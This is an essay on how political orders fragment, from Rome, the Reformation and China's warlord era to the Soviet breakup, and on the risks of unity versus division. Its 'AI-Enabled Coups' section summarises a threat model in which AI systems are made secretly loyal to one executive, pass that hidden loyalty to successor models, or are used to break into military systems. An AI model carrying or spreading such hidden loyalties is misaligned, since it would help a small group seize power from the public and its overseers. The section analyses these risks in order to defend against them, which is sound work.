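Historians disagree about how much people lost. Many now hold that Roman rulers peacefully accommodated the newcomers and that Roman culture slowly turned into something else. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005) thinks this account is far too gentle, and much of his evidence is pottery. Roman potters made good, standardised wares in huge quantities, and even poor people far from the kilns used them. He finds nothing comparable in the West again until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later. Cloth and grain leave much less behind than pottery, but if traders stopped shipping plates, they had probably stopped shipping those goods too.

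After Roman rule ended, builders in Britain stopped using mortared stone and brick, and nobody minted coins there for about two centuries. In *The End of The Roman Empire*, Ward-Perkins calls the archaeological case for an abrupt ending unarguable. That is fair for Britain, but the decline was slower in Italy and came later still in North Africa.

Population is much harder to estimate. Rome itself may have had half a million inhabitants in 400 and probably had well under 100,000 by the late sixth century, after losing its African grain and changing hands repeatedly in war. In the countryside, archaeologists find far fewer sites from after 400 than from before. But people who lived in wooden houses and ate from wooden bowls left few traces, so the rural population may have fallen less than the number of sites did. Plague also struck in the 540s, and the climate had turned colder a few years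 earlier, so the political break-up cannot account for all of the decline.

Lead in Greenland's ice, which came from Roman smelters, is weaker evidence than it looks that civilisation declined when Rome fell, though it is popular. *When Rome fell civilization did decline* (2013) cites it, but a more detailed record that Joseph McConnell and colleagues published in 2018 shows that the lead fell sharply in the second century, during a plague. Much of the drop therefore happened more than 200 years before the western empire broke up.

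No one ever reunited the western Roman Empire. The eastern emperor Justinian reconquered North Africa and Italy between 533 and 554, but the war ruined much of Italy, and the Lombards invaded it fourteen years later. Charlemagne's empire broke up within half a century of his coronation in 800. The kingdoms gained what stability they had from within, as conquerors and conquered came to share a church and a language. Some historians argue that Europe eventually gained from staying divided, but any gains came many centuries after the losses.

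### Europe's religious division, 1517 to 1648

Before 1517 nearly all western Europeans belonged to one church, which had its own courts and taxes. It had few soldiers, so its authority depended on kings and princes who punished the people it condemned as heretics. This arrangement worked for centuries, according to *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016). The Church and its allies suppressed the Waldensians and the Lollards, and burned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus in 1415.

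It stopped working when some rulers refused to cooperate. Martin Luther began by attacking the sale of indulgences, which promised relief from punishment for sins, and the ruler of Saxony protected him. Other princes and city councils soon saw what they could gain. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) describes the old arrangement as a trade in which the Church gave rulers legitimacy in return for control over resources. Once a second church could also offer legitimacy, rulers could demand better terms, and the Reformation moved a huge amount of wealth from religious to secular uses.

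The number of successors depends on what one counts. By 1648 the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories, recognised three kinds of Christian: Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists. England had its own national church, and Anabaptists and other small groups had legal protection almost nowhere. Divisions also ran between neighbouring towns. Of the empire's 65 imperial cities, 50 accepted the Reformation, some only for a time.

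The wars that followed were among the worst in European history. Historians commonly put the deaths in the French wars of 1562 to 1598 at two to four million, though the records are poor. Estimates of the Holy Roman Empire's population loss in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 range from about 15 per cent to more than a third. Disease and hunger caused most of the deaths. Religion was only part of the cause, since Catholic France funded Protestant armies and later joined their side to weaken the Habsburgs.

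Settlements worked once the parties stopped trying to agree on doctrine. In 1555, the Peace of Augsburg let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and it kept a general religious war out of Germany for 63 years. But it left out the Calvinists, and each time a prince converted, he upset the balance. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 fixed both problems by including Calvinists and tying rights of worship and church property largely to the situation in 1624, so a ruler's conversion no longer changed his subjects' religion. It also introduced an early form of power-sharing in the imperial parliament, where Catholics and Protestants would negotiate religious questions as separate bodies so that neither could outvote the other.

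### Did printing cause the wars?

Johann Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. Estimates of the volumes printed by 1500 range from about eight million to 20 million, and *What is an Incunabulum?* puts the total for the following century at almost 200 million. Luther's early writings sold over 300,000 copies in three years. These figures alone don't show that making information easier to spread broke Europe apart, or that AI could do the same.

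Samuel Hammond argues in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that printing helped cause the English Civil War. He concedes that the press was two centuries old when the war began in 1642, but says that printing had only just started to grow explosively. In his account, cheap print first showed people that their neighbours thought differently. Then, when controls on the press collapsed, radical Protestants could find each other and organise against the established church. Parliament was meanwhile disputing the king's authority, and the two conflicts escalated until Parliament's side executed the king in 1649.

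Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. A society could change its customs, build thicker walls or police the glasses, but it could not carry on as before. He thinks AI will likewise put liberal democracies at risk of either becoming states that watch everyone or collapsing, with new organisations replacing the old institutions.

His chronology weakens his argument. He dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, a year after the fighting began, but they had broken down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the royal court that enforced them. In 1643 Parliament tried to bring licensing back. The flood of pamphlets therefore followed a political crisis that had begun with a revolt in Scotland and a king who had run out of money. Print may well have made that crisis worse, but the crisis had also ended the controls on printing. A theory that allows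 a delay of two hundred years is also hard to refute, because almost any period that long includes a war.

Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested part of the claim by examining whether cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In the raw data, cities with presses were slightly less likely to convert. This simple comparison gives the wrong answer because large cities and seats of bishops attracted printers, and bishops resisted the Reformation.

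Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument. Gutenberg's assistants and partners kept the technique for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from the town roughly in circles. If distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, the differences in printing due to distance alone can be used to estimate how presses affected religion. Rubin also allowed for each city's size, its distance from Luther's Wittenberg and several other traits.

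| Effect of a press by 1500 on the chance that a city was Protestant | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other traits held constant | no clear effect | +9 points | +11 points |
| Distance from Mainz as instrument | +52 points | +44 points | +29 points |

The larger estimates depend heavily on the instrument, distance from Mainz. Rubin found that this distance did not predict which cities had bishops or were growing quickly before printing arrived, which supports using it. But when he used a different statistical method, the effect for 1600 disappeared. The early effect is more convincing because it fits what historians know about how preachers used pamphlets.

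In *Media, markets and institutional change*, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found that cities with more competing printers in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant material. Competition mattered most where city governments had the least independence from feudal lords. Printers might have moved to places where people already wanted reform, so a later version of the paper, *New media and competition* (2019), used changes in competition caused by printers' deaths, which had little to do with a city's religion. The links between competition, Protestant content and new institutions held up.

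Rubin measured whether a city was Protestant, and Dittmar and Seabold measured what printers published and which institutions cities adopted. None of this research measured war. Many cities converted after a council vote, and in some, people smashed statues. Rubin's main estimates also exclude England, because he had to drop countries where every city had the same religion. In *The reformation and the book*, Andrew Pettegree and Matthew Hall doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere in Europe. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found that the Reformation also affected printing, by leading printers to use everyday languages instead of Latin.

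Printing seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for religious war. Hus's followers fought off five crusades between 1420 and 1431, decades before Gutenberg. Venice was Europe's leading printing centre by 1500, yet Italy had no religious civil war. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the effect of early presses was shrinking by 1600 and the deadliest of the religious wars began in 1618.

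Printing probably helped Protestantism spread too fast for the Church to crush it, which made religious wars possible in places that would otherwise have stayed Catholic. Whether a divided place then went to war depended on princes, armies and the terms on offer. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) used Dittmar and Seabold's work to suggest that competition for attention online may be driving today's political turmoil. That extrapolates a long way from evidence about sixteenth-century printers, but the article also quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara calling technology "an accelerant", which is about right.

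### China's warlord period, 1916 to 1928

After the last emperor abdicated in 1912, China's new republic depended on one man, Yuan Shikai. He had built the country's strongest army, and its generals obeyed him personally. But the provinces already had their own troops and kept much of their tax revenue.

Yuan wrecked this arrangement by declaring himself emperor at the end of 1915. Several provinces rebelled, and he gave up the title before he died in June 1916. His generals would not obey one another, and none could defeat all the others.

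Counts of China's factions vary widely. Three groups of generals dominated the north, and Sun Yat-sen's Nationalists set up a rival government in the southern city of Guangzhou in 1917. A list of every commander who ruled his own territory would have hundreds of names or more. The effective number of factions, a measure that gives little weight to small armies, was much lower.

One common institution that survived, the foreign-run customs service, made matters worse. It kept collecting duties at the ports, paid China's foreign debts first, and passed what was left to whichever government held Beijing, because other countries recognised that government. This made the capital worth far more than the land around it, and only one faction could hold it at a time. The northern generals fought major wars over it in 1920, 1922 and 1924.

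No reliable count exists of the deaths in China's warlord era. The number of men under arms grew from roughly half a million in 1916 to about two million in 1928, and their commanders paid them by looting, forcing farmers to grow opium and collecting land taxes years in advance. Famine killed about half a million people in northern China in 1920 and 1921, and several million more in the years after 1928. Drought started both famines, but armies had taken grain, animals and railway wagons that could have kept people alive. How many of these deaths to blame on the warlords is a matter of judgement.

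In the big coastal cities, by contrast, modern industry grew quickly, and the economic historian Thomas Rawski has argued that income per person rose between the two world wars. Unlike farmers in the path of an army, a critic of one general could often move to a city that another controlled, so writers and students also had more freedom than under the governments before or after.

The Nationalists ended China's warlord period by force, with a good deal of bargaining. In 1926 they marched north with about 100,000 soldiers and Soviet weapons. They defeated some warlords and won over others by making them generals in the Nationalist army, often with their troops and provinces intact. Beijing fell in June 1928, and the ruler of Manchuria accepted the new government in December.

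The Nationalists' unification of China in 1928 was weak because the men who had joined them still had their own armies. In 1930 several of these men rebelled, and more than a million soldiers fought in the war that followed. Japan seized Manchuria the next year. No government controlled the whole mainland until the Communists won the civil war in 1949, so 1928 is a convenient end date for the fragmentation but overstates what the Nationalists achieved.

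### Three federations, 1991 to 1993

Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union were all federations of republics ruled by a communist party. Their constitutions gave the republics parliaments, borders and wide powers, but the party made the important decisions, so the constitutions mattered little until the party lost control.

That happened in all three between 1989 and 1991. Free elections made republic leaders answerable to their own voters and gave them a reason to blame the central government for a failing economy, and several republics stopped sending it taxes. These similar failures had very different results.

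| | Yugoslavia | Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that emerged | 7, including Kosovo, which many countries don't recognise | 2 | 15 |
| People living in the "wrong" republic | Serbs were about 12% of Croatia and 31% of Bosnia | Few Czechs in Slovakia or Slovaks in the Czech lands | About 25 million Russians outside Russia |
| What happened to the army | It came under Serbian control | The two sides divided it | Most of it went to Russia, some to other republics |
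| Deaths in the 1990s | About 130,000 to 140,000 | None | Perhaps 100,000 to 200,000, in wars on the edges |

Czechoslovakia split because two politicians found it convenient. After the 1992 elections, the Czech leader Václav Klaus wanted rapid market reform, while the Slovak leader Vladimír Mečiar wanted slower reform and more power for Slovakia. Polls showed that most people in both republics opposed separation, but the two men never held a referendum. They divided most federal property two to one, in line with population. The common currency lasted less than six weeks and trade between the two countries fell, but neither side wanted any significant territory the other held.

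In Yugoslavia, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević insisted that if the country broke up, all Serbs must be able to stay in one state. Croatia's Serbs remembered the mass murder of Serbs there in the Second World War and had no reason to trust the new government's promises, which was a severe form of the commitment problem. They also had an army on their side. The main difference between Croatia and Slovenia was that hardly any Serbs lived in Slovenia, where the fighting lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people. The war in Bosnia, where no border could have separated the groups cleanly, killed about 100,000.

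This explanation is good but incomplete. Where people lived determined what a leader could fight over, but the leader still decided whether to fight. The explanation predicts a war between Russia and its neighbours in 1991, because millions of Russians lived in eastern Ukraine and northern Kazakhstan, and Russia had by far the largest army. But Boris Yeltsin was using Russia's independence to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and he needed the other republics' leaders to do it, so in December 1991 he accepted the existing borders.

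The Soviet break-up still did a lot of harm. Wars in Tajikistan, Chechnya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Georgia and Moldova probably killed about as many people as the Yugoslav wars, though in a population twelve times as large. Russia's output fell by around 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998, and life expectancy for Russian men dropped by about six years in the first half of the 1990s. Nobody can neatly separate the effects of the break-up from those of abandoning central planning.

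Outside force did much to end the Yugoslav wars. A Croatian offensive and NATO air strikes led to the Dayton agreement of 1995, which kept Bosnia as one state with two largely self-governing parts, and NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 until its troops left Kosovo. The division of the Soviet Union looked settled until Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. That war has killed far more people than all the post-Soviet wars of the 1990s combined, so anyone who judged the break-up in 2013 would have badly underestimated how many deaths it would lead to.

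### How the Soviet nuclear weapons came under one owner

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear weapons, about 29,000 of them, were left in four countries. Ukraine had the third-largest arsenal in the world. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, worried about a "Yugoslavia with nukes".

The figures outside Russia are estimates, and sources differ most on tactical weapons, which are meant for short-range use on a battlefield. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is from Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022) and the second is from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

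| | Strategic (long-range) warheads | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | about 1,840 or 1,900 | about 2,600 or 2,275 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 in both | uncertain |
| Belarus | 81 or 100 | over 100, or 725 |

In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their nuclear weapons, they could lose about 250. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) reports that none were lost.

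The first reason was technical. Soviet engineers had built the missile force as a single system, with command lines that ran to Moscow, so Ukraine had missiles on its soil that it could not launch. According to the Kyiv Post, a December 1991 agreement gave the three states other than Russia a veto over any launch until the weapons were gone. But they had no physical means to enforce it. When Ukrainian officials asked for a blocking switch in 1992, the head of the firm that designed missile guidance systems told them it could not be added without Russia's consent.

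The tactical weapons were more worrying because they were smaller and easier to move. Soviet commanders had quietly begun withdrawing them from the outer republics to Russia in the late 1980s. In the autumn of 1991, US President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced large withdrawals, which made the operation easier to justify politically. Ukraine stopped its shipments early in 1992 because it had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads, but resumed them in April after the Ukrainian and Russian presidents agreed on inspections. The last tactical weapons left Ukraine by that summer's deadline.

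The Soviet and Russian military must have done most of the early work, because Bush signed the American programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar into law only in December 1991. The National Security Archive credits much of the success to that programme, which provided $400 million in its first year. The money mattered more later, for dismantling missiles and securing laboratories. Russian nuclear centres were not paying salaries on time in 1993, and thieves took small amounts of weapons-grade uranium in the 1990s.

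In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, nobody could carry out the treaty without Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had some of the missiles on their land and could refuse to let inspectors in. But if the three joined as heirs to the Soviet Union, they might also claim a right to its bombs, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows only five countries to have them. The Lisbon Protocol settled the problem in May 1992. One article recognised Russia and the three new states as Soviet successors for the purposes of START, and another committed the three to join the NPT as countries without nuclear weapons, leaving Russia as the only nuclear power of the four.

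Belarus and Kazakhstan went along fairly quickly, but Ukraine bargained for two more years. Its parliament, influenced by the Chernobyl disaster, had declared in 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. Politicians who feared Russia then began to insist that Ukraine owned the warheads on its territory and should be paid for them. Budjeryn argues that very few wanted a permanent deterrent. Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain the warheads, so keeping them would have tied it to the country it was trying to break away from. It also badly needed Western loans.

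Under a deal reached in January 1994, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power stations to compensate it for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would cover the cost by buying uranium from dismantled Russian weapons. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996. The Arms Control Association reports that Belarus and Kazakhstan met their START obligations late that year.

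This fully succeeded in keeping weapons out of new hands, but nobody had agreed to defend Ukraine if Russia broke its word. Ukrainian leaders knew this and had asked for stronger guarantees, which Washington refused. It is doubtful that the missiles would have protected the country in 2014, since Ukraine would first have had to gain control of them, at great expense and against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. The method also relied on unusual conditions: one obvious successor state, a command system already run from its capital, and two great powers that wanted the same result.

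### What the cases share

In all four cases the centre lost money and armed support before it lost its formal standing. Valentinian III was still emperor when he could no longer pay his soldiers, and Beijing still had ambassadors when it governed little beyond northern China. Tax receipts and the obedience of troops are therefore better warning signs than declarations of independence. Except in the Roman case, the pieces formed mostly around units that already had their own rulers and revenues: German principalities, Chinese provinces and federal republics.

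The number of successor states has little to do with how much harm a breakup does. The Soviet Union broke into fifteen states and Yugoslavia into seven, yet Yugoslavia lost a much larger share of its people in the 1990s. Competing claims to the same land or the same capital mattered more, as did whether anyone with an army thought those claims were worth a war.

These fragmentations were slow to end, and the endings were rarely final. In Germany, a treaty that let each side keep its beliefs lasted, but it came only after thirty years of war. Conquest nominally united China for two years, after which the victors' own allies rebelled. Czechoslovakia had the least to divide, and its break-up was the only one of these that was both quick and lasting.

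These patterns come from a seriously biased sample, because all four orders were chosen for having broken up. Suppose that a hundred states lose control of their taxes, and that ten fall apart while ninety recover. The risk of collapse is 10 per cent, but it looks nearly certain to anyone who studies only the ten, and historians write far fewer books about the ninety. The political scientist Barbara Geddes warned in 1990 that studies which pick cases by their outcome can produce confident and wrong conclusions in this way.

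To test an explanation of why an order fragmented, we can compare it with orders that survived a similar shock. The eastern Roman Empire also faced Goths and Huns, but it outlived the western one by almost a thousand years. Constantinople's walls and a strait kept the invaders of the fifth century out of its richest provinces. The East therefore kept the revenue from those provinces, which supports the idea that lost revenue ruined the West. The Swiss confederation similarly survived a religious split, although its Catholic and Protestant cantons fought several short wars.

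The end of communism is the best comparison because so many countries went through it at once. Valerie Bunce, another political scientist, pointed out in 1999 that all three of the region's federations broke up, while states such as Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria kept their borders. Already having their own republics probably made it easier for regions to leave. But the federations were also more ethnically mixed, which is why communist leaders had made them federations, so we cannot separate the two causes by comparing these countries. Russia also complicates the pattern, because it was itself a federation with about twenty ethnic republics and it held together, though it fought two wars in Chechnya to do so.

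## How much division is too much

Russia stayed whole in the 1990s partly because its army flattened Grozny, the Chechen capital. A ruthless enough government can often hold its territory together. A world government without rivals could in principle end fragmentation everywhere, but it could also become a tyranny that nobody could escape or overthrow. Anyone trying to prevent fragmentation therefore has to decide how much of it to keep.

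### The case for a single authority

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule.

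In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could stop an arms race that neither rival can end alone, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, or keep one small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else.

An agency that can end an arms race won't necessarily use its power well, and Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. When a state goes bad today, its neighbours limit the damage. They may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do these things.

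Creating a singleton would also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that trying to do so by force could do great harm. Because of the commitment problem, states that expected to lose their independence would have a reason to fight while they still could. Some global problems, such as the damage to the ozone layer, have not needed a common ruler, so the argument for a singleton is strongest where a single cheat can ruin the result and nobody can reliably detect cheating.

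### What Europe gained and lost by staying divided

The best-known historical argument for division is about Europe after the fall of Rome. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the most important precondition for modern economic growth was that no empire ever again ruled most of Europe. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. Scheidel examines seven moments, from Justinian's reconquests to Napoleon's wars, when someone might have rebuilt an empire on Rome's scale, and concludes that no small change to events would have been enough to bring one about.

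Competition is central to his explanation. A ruler who suppressed a useful idea risked losing it to a rival, and people with unwelcome proposals could try another court. Portugal's king turned Columbus down before Castile paid for his voyage. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, adds that Europe's weak medieval rulers had to bargain with their nobles, which over time made their governments more stable and laid the foundations for stronger states.

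Europe might instead have stayed divided because of some early advantage that also made it rich. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) tested whether geography alone could explain the division. Their simulation split the world into hexagonal cells, each starting as an independent state in 1000 BCE. In every five-year period, neighbouring cells could go to war, more often where the land was productive. States with more resources were more likely to win and annex the loser's cell. Mountains, seas and extreme temperatures made conquest harder, and border cells sometimes broke away.

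The simulation ran 30 times, up to the year 1500. Its measure of unity was the sum of the squares of each state's share of territory, and one divided by that sum is the effective number of factions. China's sum rose to nearly 1, meaning that one state held almost all the territory. Europe's was still about 0.2, equivalent to five states of equal size.

The researchers then removed all the obstacles to conquest from the map. China still unified first, but Europe followed a few centuries later. When they kept the obstacles and made all land equally productive, the results barely changed. China lost its head start only when they made both changes, so either the position of the mountains or the large fertile plain in northern China is enough to produce it. Europe's mountains separate its main population centres, whereas China's are mostly in the south and west, which answers the historian Philip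 Hoffman's objection that China is more mountainous than Europe.

The simulation explains why Europe stayed divided but doesn't show that division made it rich. Coastlines and rivers could have helped trade directly, whatever the number of states. Scheidel argues that nearly every rival theory of Europe's rise depends on the absence of empire, but a claim that fits so many theories is hard to test. Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) adds that the decisive factor is harder to isolate because the world's regions influenced one another. Europe's armies, for example, relied on gunpowder, a Chinese invention. Southeast Asia was also divided but did not industrialise first. Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues contrast its many small, fragile states with Europe's medium-sized ones, so even the favourable evidence supports only moderate division.

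Europe paid heavily for its competition. Scheidel conceded to Stanford News (2019) that the 1,500 years up to the Second World War were full of conflict. Koyama's figures for the size of armies give some idea of the burden:

| | Year | Soldiers as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Qing China | 1700 | 0.5% |
| England and France | 1695 | 2% |
| Prussia | 1750 | 4% |
| Sweden | 1707 | 8.5% |

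At the Chinese rate, France would have had about 100,000 soldiers instead of 400,000. The First World War later killed perhaps 15 to 20 million people, and the Second killed at least 60 million. Part of the economic gain may even have come from deaths in earlier wars. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argued in 2013 that early modern wars raised wages by spreading disease, which left more land for each survivor.

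Empire did not guarantee peace either. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 probably killed 20 to 30 million people in China. Europe's divided system survived its wars because the losing states survived, copied the winners and tried again. But states that fight a nuclear war may not recover, so Europe's success is a poor guide to how many heavily armed rivals the world can safely have now.

### Overlapping authorities and distinct cultures

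The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found benefits from division on a much smaller scale. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge America's small police departments into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found that the smaller ones patrolled and answered calls at least as well. The right number of organisations depended on the service. The most efficient metropolitan areas had many forces on patrol but only a few organisations running support services such as crime laboratories.

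In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. They had clear rules about who could use the resource. Users watched each other, punished first offences lightly and had an easy way to settle quarrels. She called a system of many overlapping authorities "polycentric", and later argued that cities and regions should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty.

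However, the police departments she studied answered to common courts, and many of the villagers lived under governments that let them make their own rules. These are cases of decentralisation rather than fragmentation, so they are good evidence that one authority need not run everything, but weak evidence about armed factions that reject the authority of any court.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the world has too few distinct cultures. He argues in his essays on "cultural drift" that cultures once improved through something like natural selection. There were many small peasant cultures, and those with harmful habits starved, lost wars or copied their neighbours. Trade and mass media have since merged most of them into a few large ones, while wealth and peace let badly adapted cultures survive. Customs still change quickly, but hardly anything removes the harmful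 changes. Hanson's main example is low birth rates, which he expects to shrink the world's population and slow innovation.

South Korea, Italy and Iran differ greatly in religion and politics, yet all three have too few births to replace their populations. This could mean that they have joined one world culture, as Hanson believes. But contraception, schooling and city life could lower birth rates even in cultures that share little else, and having more cultures would not prevent that. In the past, selection among cultures also worked largely through famine and conquest, which nobody should want to bring back. Cultural variety doesn't require political division either, since the Amish keep their own way of life and have large families under the protection of American courts and soldiers.

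### Tyranny without an outside

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, fears political unity more than cultural unity. In *What the Future Holds*, a summary of his chapter in a book on global catastrophes, he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell within thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

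Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes. A totalitarian ruler needs heirs who still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. Some of those leaders then lose their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out every outside influence. Caplan put the chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand at 5 per cent, which he admitted was guesswork.

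North Korea fits only part of this theory. It has cut its people off from the outside world and passed power down twice within one family, which supports Caplan's point about isolation. But it has survived next to a far richer and freer South Korea, so rivals do not reliably bring a totalitarian state down. A permanent world tyranny would also have to conquer or inherit the whole world before it could entrench itself. Caplan's 5 per cent is therefore not much use as an estimate, but he identifies a real danger of unity, which is that nobody outside a world state could help if it went wrong.

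### AI-enabled coups

A tyranny could also begin with a coup in one powerful country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design could make these people unnecessary. The paper identifies three risk factors.

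The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. In a crisis, for example, an army might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

The head of an AI company could also order its internal AI systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and an army could eventually deploy some of them without knowing about the loyalty.

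The last is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. A few executives or officials could use it to break into military systems or to design and build weapons in secret. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because outside inspectors would have weaker AI than the people they inspect.

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If one supplier corrupted its systems, the others' systems could monitor and, ideally, resist them. The suppliers would also need to use AI from different developers, since five robot makers relying on one company's AI could all share the same hidden loyalty or security flaw. Competition would also give each developer a reason to sell its best systems instead of keeping them for itself.

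Having several suppliers would help much less against open loyalty, because five companies could all build robots that obey the president. To address this, Forethought suggests dividing command so that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The number of suppliers may also matter less than how quickly other forces react to a coup attempt. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A supplier that built a fifth of an army's robots could succeed in the same way.

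Division also has drawbacks. Forethought concedes that a single national AI project could reduce racing between developers, invest more in safety and protect its models better against theft. It still advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make this necessary. Its report describes the drawbacks of each choice but does not estimate how likely a coup is with one project or with several, so it does not settle which risk is larger.

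### The corridor between despotism and disorder

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe the dangers of both too much and too little central power. They plot the power of the state against the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, vote and otherwise hold rulers to account. They call a state that is much stronger than society a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful ruler. China is their main modern example. A state too weak to govern the groups within it, such as Lebanon's, is an "absent Leviathan".

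A narrow corridor lies between the two, where state and society are about equally strong. There the state can keep order and provide services, while courts, voters and civic groups keep it under control. As one side grows stronger, the other must too. A government that gains new powers to tax or watch people needs stronger courts and a stronger press to restrain it, and a more demanding public needs a more capable government. If one side falls too far behind, the country leaves the corridor and tends to drift further away from it.

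People without a state are not necessarily free. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Tiv of Nigeria used witchcraft accusations to bring down anyone who was becoming too powerful. This prevented despotism, but it also kept the Tiv from building a state and subjected them to strict customs.

The theory's main weakness is that nobody has a good independent measure of society's power, so when a country turns despotic, it is easy to say afterwards that its society was too weak. Civic groups can also help a would-be despot. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017) that the Nazi Party recruited members faster in German towns with more clubs and associations. The corridor is still a useful warning that anyone who strengthens a state against factions must also give more power to courts, parliaments and voters.

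### Which dangers grow with the number of centres

Whether division makes a disaster more or less likely depends mainly on how many centres of power have to fail before it happens.

| Danger | How many centres must fail | Effect of more centres |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent world tyranny | All of them | Less likely |
| An error that ruins everyone | All of them, in the same way | Less likely if they decide separately |
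| A catastrophic accident | One | More likely |
| A deliberate attack | One | More likely |
| An arms race | Two rivals | Possible only with at least two, and harder to stop with more |

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 shows what can happen when one mistake is repeated across a country. Mao's government imposed disastrous farming policies on almost the whole mainland, and around 30 million people died. Hong Kong and Taiwan, which had other governments, escaped the famine.

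To compare the two kinds of risk, suppose that over some period each centre has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident, all independently. With n centres, the chance that all become tyrannies is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Centres | Tyranny everywhere | At least one catastrophic accident | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
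| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 10% | 10% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for many other values. The first few centres provide nearly all the protection against tyranny, while each additional one raises the risk of an accident.

In reality the protection is weaker, because centres copy each other's policies and a tyranny can conquer its neighbours. Ten centres that all make the same mistakes are no safer from tyranny than one. The "either" column also gives the two disasters equal weight, although a permanent tyranny would be worse than an accident that people could recover from. Someone who gives tyranny more weight should accept more division.

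The same arithmetic explains why division helps innovation. If each court has a 20 per cent chance of backing a strange new idea, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five will back it. Having more independent decision-makers makes it more likely that someone will back a better telescope, but also that someone will back a more contagious virus, so the right number of decision-makers differs from one subject to another.

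### Common rules on a few dangerous matters

The most attractive compromise is to let many centres govern themselves in most things, with binding common rules on the few matters where one failure could harm everyone. Even a singleton could work this way. Bostrom imagines one that contains many independent groups and enforces only certain background conditions, such as basic security.

Smallpox is a working example on a small scale. After vaccination wiped out the disease, governments agreed to keep the remaining virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the World Health Organization inspects both. At least officially, this left only two places where an accident could start, without reducing the number of independent countries.

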